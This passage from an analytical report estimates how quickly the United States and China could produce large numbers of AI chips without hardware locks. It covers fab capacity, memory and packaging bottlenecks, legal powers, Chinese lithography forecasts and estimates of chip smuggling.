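Intel is the other large producer, and it develops its manufacturing processes in the United States. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, gives output of up to 15,000 wafers a month at the two sites that run 18A, Intel's newest process in production. Tom's Hardware puts the full capacity of one of them, Fab 52 in Arizona, at around 40,000. Intel has begun installing production tools at the neighbouring Fab 62 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*). Its next process, 14A,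 should enter volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Intel originally expected chips from its Ohio site in 2025 but now aims to begin operations there in 2030–31 (EconoTimes, *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*).

A government could not count on Intel having idle production lines. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. An emergency order would therefore displace Intel's own processors. Nvidia and Google also design their main AI chips for TSMC's processes, and adapting one of these designs to Intel's 18A process would probably take a year or two.

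Samsung has a fab in Taylor, Texas, where it plans to make 2-nanometre-class chips. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla that included AI chips from Taylor. At the time, it expected to open the plant in 2026. It is safer to leave the plant out of estimates of US capacity until its production line has a record of output and yield.

### Packaging, memory and lithography

Wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TrendForce reported this of the first batches for Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Particle.news' *TSMC Arizona Produces First Nvidia Blackwell Wafer* reports the same of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the Phoenix fab can make but nobody in the country can yet package using TSMC's CoWoS method. TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. The American packaging company Amkor is building another in the state,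 which TSMC's chairman expects to be ready for commercial work around 2027 or 2028.

Intel is the exception. Its plant in New Mexico uses a method called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, whereas CoWoS lays one large interposer under all the chips. Intel has already used EMIB to join processors to HBM, and Schilling reports in *Fertigung in Intel 14A* that it has outside customers. There are few so far. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's 2025 revenue from external manufacturing clients at $307 million, mostly for advanced packaging. If packaging an H100-class chip costs about $500, roughly 15 percent of the component cost of an H200, that revenue would cover about 600,000 chips. This is an upper limit, because Intel does some of its packaging in Malaysia and part of the revenue came from other work.

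Memory is the larger gap. Micron is the only American maker of HBM, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts its share of the world market at 15 percent. The larger target would take only about a fifth of Micron's yearly output, but Micron makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Its established American memory fab, in Manassas, Virginia, makes older types of memory. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027 and from its site in New York State around 2030. SK Hynix has planned an HBM packaging plant in Indiana for 2028, but the plant would stack memory dies from South Korea. None of these projects was scheduled to deliver American-made HBM in volume by late 2026.

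American fabs depend on the Dutch company ASML for their EUV machines, and ASML depends on its subsidiary Cymer, which makes the light sources in San Diego. The US government could therefore maintain the supply of this important part, but American industry could not build a whole machine.

### Ordering chips without the lock

A fab can make chips without the lock because it prints whatever pattern is on its masks, the plates that a lithography machine copies onto the wafer. If the security hardware sits beside the processor, as in the flexHEG design, the assembler can leave it out. If it is part of the processor, the designer can reuse an older layout or delete the lock and pay for new masks.

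The machines and engineers belong to private companies, however, so a government needs legal power over them. In the United States, this power would come chiefly from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, and it protects companies that comply from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Federal agencies already routinely use the act to give military purchases priority.

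The act is better suited to moving an order ahead of others than to getting a new product made. Its regulations allow a company to refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply. A firm that had sold only governed chips for years could argue that it does not supply unlocked ones. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it.

Seizing a plant would be harder. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a priority order, but only if the order is for the exclusive use of the armed forces or for the government's atomic energy programme. An order for a military AI cluster might qualify, but one for a commercial AI company's cluster probably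 would not.

If Congress had made chip locks compulsory, a president could not lawfully order unlocked chips unless Congress repealed the requirement or the statute contained an emergency waiver. Congress could authorize unlocked chips even if an earlier treaty prohibited them, because American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. A president could therefore remove the legal barriers within weeks if Congress cooperated, but otherwise litigation might take longer than fabricating the wafers.

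TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have to obey US government orders like any other firm in the country, but those orders would not cover its parent's engineers, masks and software in Taiwan.

### If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands keep supplying

A government that refuses to sign a licence can also refuse an export permit. This scenario therefore assumes that the refusal comes from other keyholders, such as China, and that the three supplier countries side with Washington or have no vote.

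American designers would then order unlocked versions of their chips from the usual factories. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, this product line alone would meet the smaller target in five days and the larger in less than seven weeks.

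The wait before the first delivery would be longer than the production run. A new wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab, and going from finished die to shipped product takes another 16 weeks, so the first unlocked chips would arrive after about seven months. The delay would be shorter if the lock were a separate part, because the factories could then finish the dies already in progress and leave the lock out.

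Electricity would not delay a rebuild. Rhodium Group expects equipment backlogs and grid connection queues to limit new American supply through 2030, but a rebuild would reuse sites whose governed chips had stopped drawing power.

### If they stop

Without the three countries, the United States would still have the Phoenix fab, Intel's fabs and every lithography machine already installed. But Phoenix would have to run without its parent, TSMC, which moves engineering knowledge from its research centre to its fabs through a programme called One Team and uses a central system to keep recipes and tool settings uniform at its largest sites. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* attributes much of TSMC's edge to its engineers and to knowledge held by a few people. Local staff have run the N4 line since 2024 and could probably keep it going. Losing TSMC's support would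 do more harm to the 3-nanometre fab, which still has to get through its first production ramp.

Dutch service engineers would also leave. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would cut off maintenance for chipmaking tools in China, and Rhodium Group says that without servicing and spare parts those tools would degrade and eventually fail. The same would happen in Arizona, but a rebuild needs so few wafers that the machines would not have to last long. The fab could print a million processors in its first three months and store the dies until memory and packaging were ready.

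Memory would then limit the pace. An H100-class memory stack contains eight memory dies on top of a base die. If each memory die covers 121 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 520, and if half of them end up in working stacks, it provides about 33 stacks. The smaller target would take about 15,000 memory wafers, and the larger about 150,000. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need three to four weeks for the smaller target and seven to eight months for the larger. Starting production would take much longer, because Micron would have to add the vertical wiring and stacking steps to an American line, which could take 18 months to 3 years. If Japan kept cooperating, Micron's plant in Hiroshima could supply the dies, and only the stacking would have to move.

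Designers could use that time to adapt their packages to Intel's EMIB. Intel's current capacity might meet the smaller target within months, but the larger one would require an expansion or the new plants in Arizona.

The Californian company Cerebras sells a wafer-sized processor that keeps its working memory on the silicon and needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. By rated speed, each one equals about 60 H100s, so roughly 1,600 would match the smaller target. TSMC makes the processor on a 5-nanometre process closely related to the one in Phoenix. Cerebras would still have to move production there, and developers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, but this may be the fastest way to build a modest cluster without foreign memory.

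### How secure the American lead is

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, published its assessment in August 2026 as a warning against overconfidence in Washington. It divides the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and converts market shares in each into scores from 0 to 4. The United States and its partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. On chips, Rhodium mainly stresses that the American lead is shared with other countries, because it depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers in Asia and Europe for some equipment and materials. Rhodium concludes that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

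China's dominance in critical materials could hurt the United States even if it kept its allies. By Rhodium's count, China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. It produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that AI data centres use in large amounts, and it controls the supply of the magnets in chipmaking tools. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open. This matters less for a rebuild of one or two sites, because the quantities are small and a government could stockpile them.

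Rhodium also criticises the assumption that foreign governments will readily give up some sovereignty in return for American technology, and it reports growing resentment at how abruptly Washington can cut off access. This argument is more directly relevant to distributed control, because a US government that had just rejected a shared arrangement would be asking those same governments for memory and machines.

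Some analysts consider the American lead durable. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage lies in total computing power, which matters more than a narrow lead on benchmarks. On the reliance on foreign factories, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that TSMC is within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from America and its allies. Epoch AI finds China's economy 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply as that of the United States.

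These replies are convincing about a contest with China but less so about a break with the allies, because some of the equipment that ties TSMC to Washington comes from the Netherlands and Japan. They do show that a boycott would hurt everyone who joined it. Taiwanese and Korean fabs need American tools, and both countries rely on American military protection. The allies are therefore more likely to cooperate than to boycott, though Dutch cooperation is less certain than Taiwanese or Korean.

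### What the United States could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, the United States could reach the smaller target and later the larger one. It has a domestic starting point for processors, packaging and memory, and enough EUV machines for the job, although it could not replace them.

The suppliers likely to cooperate are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and probably the Netherlands. With their help, the United States could exceed the larger target several times over and return to the frontier.

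**In years**, the estimates for a break at the end of 2026, with no old unlocked chips left, are as follows.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All four suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Only Japan cooperates | 1–2.5 | 2–4 |
| No foreign help | 1.5–4 | 3–6 |

No source gives these figures. The first row is the seven-month wait for new chips plus a production run of days or weeks, with some allowance for legal delay. In the second row, the low end for the smaller target assumes wafer-sized processors or a quick start to memory stacking. The larger target takes longer because packaging has to expand. The last row adds time for making HBM dies in the United States and replacing Japanese chemicals, and its upper end allows for tool failures.

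A later break would shorten the times in the lower two rows. Locks would take roughly 4 to 8 years to cover the chips that matter, and by then the packaging plants in Arizona and Micron's fab in Boise should be running. If they open on schedule, a United States cut off in the early 2030s might need only one or two years to reach either target on its own.

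## China

China is the only country besides the United States that designs, makes and deploys its own AI chips at scale. Huawei designs the Ascend series and has the largest market share among Chinese AI chip designers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) fabricates the processors, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is starting to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese firms package the chips and run them in data centres. If China made chips without a lock, other keyholders could not switch them off, but they could slow production because Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines and chemicals.

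### How much Huawei makes

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch expected Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expected Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with the combined power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would thus make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

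An output of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year would leave China far behind the frontier, but it is almost nine times the smaller rebuilding target. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, add to the national total, although they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. Domestic buyers want more chips than Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling them abroad.

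Huawei has a cluster of these chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company documents that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts for its computing hardware. One more building should bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, just above the smaller target, and another should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its computing power at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

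*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a larger site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a gigawatt of chips would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so the site will probably take some time to fill.

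It is less certain than the totals suggest that these chips can train a frontier model, because H100-equivalents do not account for software. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips while they can get them, but to be able to train on domestic ones at a higher cost. A government that had lost its governed chips would have to accept that cost.

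Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026, but distant chips in it have to share connections that may become congested. The system will perform well only if programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

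### How SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC makes its best chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML. Lee (2026) explains in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that these machines shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water, which allows a sharper focus. EUV machines use a much shorter wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

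The narrowest line a machine can print in a row of evenly spaced lines is *k*₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k*₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion machines reach an NA of 1.35. With a practical *k*₁ of 0.28, the limit is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nanometres, so neighbouring lines are at least 80 nanometres apart from centre to centre. A 7-nanometre process needs wires about 40 nanometres apart, and some transistor features are closer still. (The "7 nanometres" in the name does not measure any part of the chip.)

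SMIC gets around the limit by multipatterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them one after another. Each pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra steps take machine time and create more chances for misalignment and defects. SMIC has made some very fine features this way, but HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* calls the method far more expensive and inefficient than EUV.

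SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nanometres with DUV lithography but apparently cannot yet get a viable yield. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

No public source gives SMIC's yield on AI chips, but Epoch offers a way to estimate it. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without defects is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. The same defect density would give a yield of only 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die, about the size of the H100's. This probably explains why Huawei gave the Ascend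 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres, whereas its predecessor had two of about 665. The formula gives a yield of 35 percent for the smaller dies and 18 percent for the larger ones.

A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a 35 percent yield about 50 of them work. Each chip uses two dies, so a wafer provides enough for 25 chips, or 12.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's chips survive packaging, which leaves about 10 H100-equivalents per wafer. The smaller target would therefore take about 10,000 wafers and the larger about 100,000. TSMC would need about a quarter as many wafers to meet the same targets with H100s.

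SMIC could produce these quantities. Huawei's planned output of Ascend 950s for 2026 requires only about 4,500 wafers a month. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and 30 million of those would require more than 90,000 wafers, nearly enough for the larger target. To rebuild faster, the government could tell Huawei to make fewer phones, which would free SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

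Slower processors make the memory problem worse because Huawei needs more of them to match an H100. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch expects in 2026 has 96 gigabytes but half the H100's speed, so matching one H100 takes two chips and 192 gigabytes. To reach the larger target, Huawei would need 8 million 24-gigabyte stacks, compared with 5 million 16-gigabyte stacks for Nvidia.

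Huawei has depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips includes 430,000 older 910Cs with memory from this stockpile or from smugglers, another 80,000 chips with smuggled memory, and only 240,000 with Chinese HBM.

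The remaining 750,000 are 950PR chips, which Epoch thinks use LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but only 40 percent of its memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation but relatively little data from memory. It would be less useful for generating the answer, and probably for training.

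The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and projects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch calculates from these figures that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. The total will be lower if packaging or SMIC's wafers run short first.

Epoch's 2026 figure for chips with Chinese HBM is about 120,000 H100-equivalents. It is low partly because CXMT added most of its capacity late in the year and a chip takes five months to finish after its memory wafer starts. Accounting for these two delays cut the figure to a quarter, so the capacity in place at the end of 2026 could supply about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, even if CXMT bought no more machines.

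| Huawei's production | H100-equivalents a year | Time to make 100,000 | Time to make 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| HBM capacity of late 2026, running for a full year | 480,000 | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 5 weeks | 1 year |

These times assume a constant rate and a production line that is already full. IFP's lower estimate of Chinese output, which gave times of five months and four years, falls between the second and third rows.

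Packaging is less of a problem. Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover much of the equipment for stacking one die on another. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips, but not before 2030. This would fit more transistors into the same area without a newer process.

### How soon China could make its own lithography machines

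SMIC and CXMT can keep expanding only if they get more immersion DUV machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, AI Futures Project, June 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when China could supply its own. It forecasts when large-scale commercial use will begin for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and for Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips. It does not count machines that only produce light or print a few working chips, because ASML needed many years to get from that stage to mass production.

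The forecasters measured how long the rest of the world took to reach each milestone and added that time to a Chinese starting date. For some estimates, the starting date comes from the history of the Chinese industry, mainly Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), its oldest lithography firm. For others, it is 2025, when China had prototypes that they matched to old ASML machines.

| Milestone | Time taken elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
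|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with DUV | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool to TSMC's 7 nm production | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV tool to TSMC's 7 nm production | SMEE's first similar tool, 2011 | 2038 |
| | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable model | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
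| 5 nm with EUV | 23 years, from the first industry consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production | National plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | The same 23 years | Larger effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production | Prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production | Prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The DUV estimates centre on the mid-2030s and the EUV estimates on the late 2030s. All of them depend on one company's experience, and changing the starting date alone moves some of them by six years.

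On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun series production of immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Two days later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with links to Huawei. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as undermining a forecast made barely a month earlier.

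The news is consistent with the forecast, because the machines have not reached its milestone. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes the first five as 28-nanometre machines that chipmakers are starting to test. Reuters' source said they needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Five a year is also very few compared with ASML's 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). JP Morgan analysts noted that high-volume production depends on yield, speed, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers, and nobody has published such results for the Chinese machines.

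The news is still evidence for an earlier date. The forecasters knew of a target to begin mass production in 2027 and expected the machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are that good, China is a year ahead of this schedule, and the forecasters' method would give 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. The AI Futures Project forecast also lists Chinese fabs adopting domestic machines as one of the most valuable signs to watch. Deliveries to SMIC and CXMT are a first step towards that.

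Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. They expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, but think it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Their DUV estimate is about how many machines China can build, while Low and colleagues ask when fabs will use them to make 7-nanometre chips in bulk. Both could be right if China first built many machines for less demanding work.

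China might move faster than ASML did because it knows which technical approaches worked, can take apart imported machines, and has hired former ASML employees. The government can also pay for research long before there is a market. Low and colleagues add that AI systems could speed up the work, though they do not estimate by how much.

There are also reasons to expect a later date. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's, so the makers of domestic machines have had little chance to learn from their use in production. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, reports that Huawei is now helping to connect suppliers with SMIC, which may change this. Chinese optics and laser suppliers also have much less experience than ASML's. The government completed its EUV prototype in early 2025, partly with components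 from old ASML machines. The prototype can generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip by late 2025.

The commercial milestone is stricter than a rebuild requires. Suppose the 100,000 wafers for the larger target each need 40 immersion exposures, or 4 million in total. One modern ASML machine can expose about 275 wafers an hour, or almost 2 million a year if it runs 80 percent of the time. Two such machines could do the work in about a year, and so could eight Chinese machines at a quarter of the speed. Aishengna's planned output through 2027 would be enough if its machines could align patterns accurately enough for 7-nanometre chips, which they have not yet been shown to do.

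### Foreign tools and chemicals

Until its own lithography machines are ready, China can expand 7-nanometre production only by importing more of them. It bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Dutch controls now block many advanced models, but Chinese fabs can still get the NXT:1980Di, which is good enough for 7 nanometres. The MATCH Act, the American bill that would cut off maintenance, would also block these imports.

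The bill would hinder growth more than a rebuild. Making the processors for a rebuild would take the equivalent of only a few machines, so SMIC could take spare parts from the rest of its fleet. CXMT would find it harder to keep expanding, because the tools that fill the vertical connections in HBM with metal are also under export controls. Chinese fabs increasingly buy domestic machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, so they are less exposed in those steps than in lithography.

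Chemicals may be a more urgent problem. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use. Japanese firms dominate that market. Photoresist usually keeps for only months, so China could not build up a large reserve. However, a rebuild would need only a small fraction of the photoresist that Chinese fabs use, and the government could save the remaining stock for AI chips while domestic firms tried to improve their own photoresist.

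### Licensed chips and the cost of a break

The United States has also considered selling China finished chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). According to licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, of the 3.4 million that companies had applied for. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

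The records, dated 11 May, mark these sales as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China, and the records do not show whether any of the approved chips arrived later. If the approved chips were all H200s and comparable AMD chips, they would amount to 0.9 to 1 million H100-equivalents. One round of licences would then supply roughly as much compute as Huawei's output for 2026 and almost meet the larger target. If any of the chips arrived before a lock existed, a Chinese government could keep them for a later break.

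China also has more to lose than the United States from a disruption of the chip trade. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed. The estimate covers both a crisis over Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies, and it is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Because it measures harm to the whole economy, it is better evidence of how willing a Chinese government would be to risk a break than of how many AI chips China could make afterwards.

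### Energy, money and people

China would need the energy lead that Rhodium Group credits it with, because Horinger's computing hardware draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Abilene's. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents would draw 2.1 gigawatts before cooling, about a tenth of China's existing data centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts that capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

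The larger target would come to about $79 billion at Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, compared with $45 billion for H100s. The Chinese state could afford this. Its main semiconductor fund plans to invest $48 billion in its current phase, and King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a new national venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies. A rebuild would be a government project, so it matters less that private investment is about 12 times larger in the United States.

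JPMorganChase lists a large supply of AI engineers among China's strengths. Experience in advanced manufacturing is scarcer, and China has acquired much of it by hiring from abroad. Liang Mong Song, who leads SMIC, previously worked at TSMC and Samsung and raised the yield of SMIC's 14-nanometre process from 3 percent to 95 percent in less than a year. People in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. SMIC's engineers have now run a 7-nanometre line for years, and they would keep that knowledge after a break.

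### What China could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, China could reach the smaller target and probably the larger one. It already makes every main part of an AI chip, but it would have to keep imported machines running and find enough photoresist.

**Fewer suppliers are likely to cooperate** with China than with the United States. China's best hope is that Japanese chemical companies and European toolmakers keep selling it what today's rules allow. They have a commercial reason to, since China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, but the US government would press them to stop. With their help, China could pass the larger target and then add about a million H100-equivalents a year from 2028, which would still leave it far behind the frontier.

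**In years**, the estimates again assume a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Today's trade in tools and chemicals continues | 0.5–1 | 1.5–2.5 |
| No foreign help | 0.5–2 | 2–6 |

No source gives these ranges. Both rows start with a wait of about seven months for the first new chips, as in the United States. During that time, CXMT could stockpile HBM and SMIC could switch wafers from phones to AI chips. The first row then follows Epoch's projected growth in Chinese HBM, with some allowance for delays. In the second row, the low end for the larger target assumes that CXMT keeps running at its late-2026 capacity. The high end applies if imported machines fail or photoresist runs out, and China has to wait for domestic replacements that can handle 7-nanometre work.

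China could rebuild much faster if the break came in the early 2030s. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, it would take about a month to reach the larger target. China could reach that scale only if its memory makers kept getting new machines, so the outcome depends heavily on whether foreign governments restrict sales of those machines before a break or only afterwards.

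## How much computing power smuggling can supply

Chinese chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand, and buyers in China have made up part of the shortfall with smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power then in China and 3 percent of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a foreign owner or government could cut off access to those chips in a break.

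Smugglers have to divert chips from legal trade and then find buyers for them, so Epoch estimated the total amount smuggled in two ways, first from the chips that went missing abroad and then from the market where they were resold.

### Counting chips that leave legal trade

To estimate diversion, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for almost 90% of that power.

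The larger case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men, including a Supermicro co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say the servers were worth $2.5 billion and went through a company in Southeast Asia. Epoch converts that value to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but it alleges that most of the Southeast Asian company's orders went there. One defendant pleaded guilty in October (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third man has not appeared in court, and Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

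The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may not be in China, so Epoch's estimate of how many arrived there ranges from none to all of them.

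Epoch then discounts the allegations for error, assuming that about 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, and scales up the result for smuggling that nobody detected. The calculation is roughly:

total = (alleged chips × accuracy × share that reached China) / detection rate

Taking the middle of the range that Epoch allows for each of the two big cases, and counting the smaller cases in full, about 191,000 H100-equivalents reached China. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 153,000. The detection rate then makes an enormous difference:

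| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This shortcut comes close to Epoch's full simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range therefore comes from the detection rate. Epoch assumes a rate of 10 to 80 percent in its main text, with a median of 25 percent, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent. The median draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The comparison makes some sense, because catching a repeat offender in any of these crimes can expose years of earlier deals, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

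Epoch treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but prosecutors allege in a December 2026 indictment that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The indictment describes more than 1,000 servers bought for delivery to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At the usual eight chips per server, Epoch may have counted at least 8,000 chips twice.

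If the Supermicro total already included all 50,000 missing chips, the shortcut's middle figure would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. The charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. If they all did and none were among the Supermicro chips, the figure would rise to about 790,000. Both results are well inside the published interval.

### Counting what sellers in China offer

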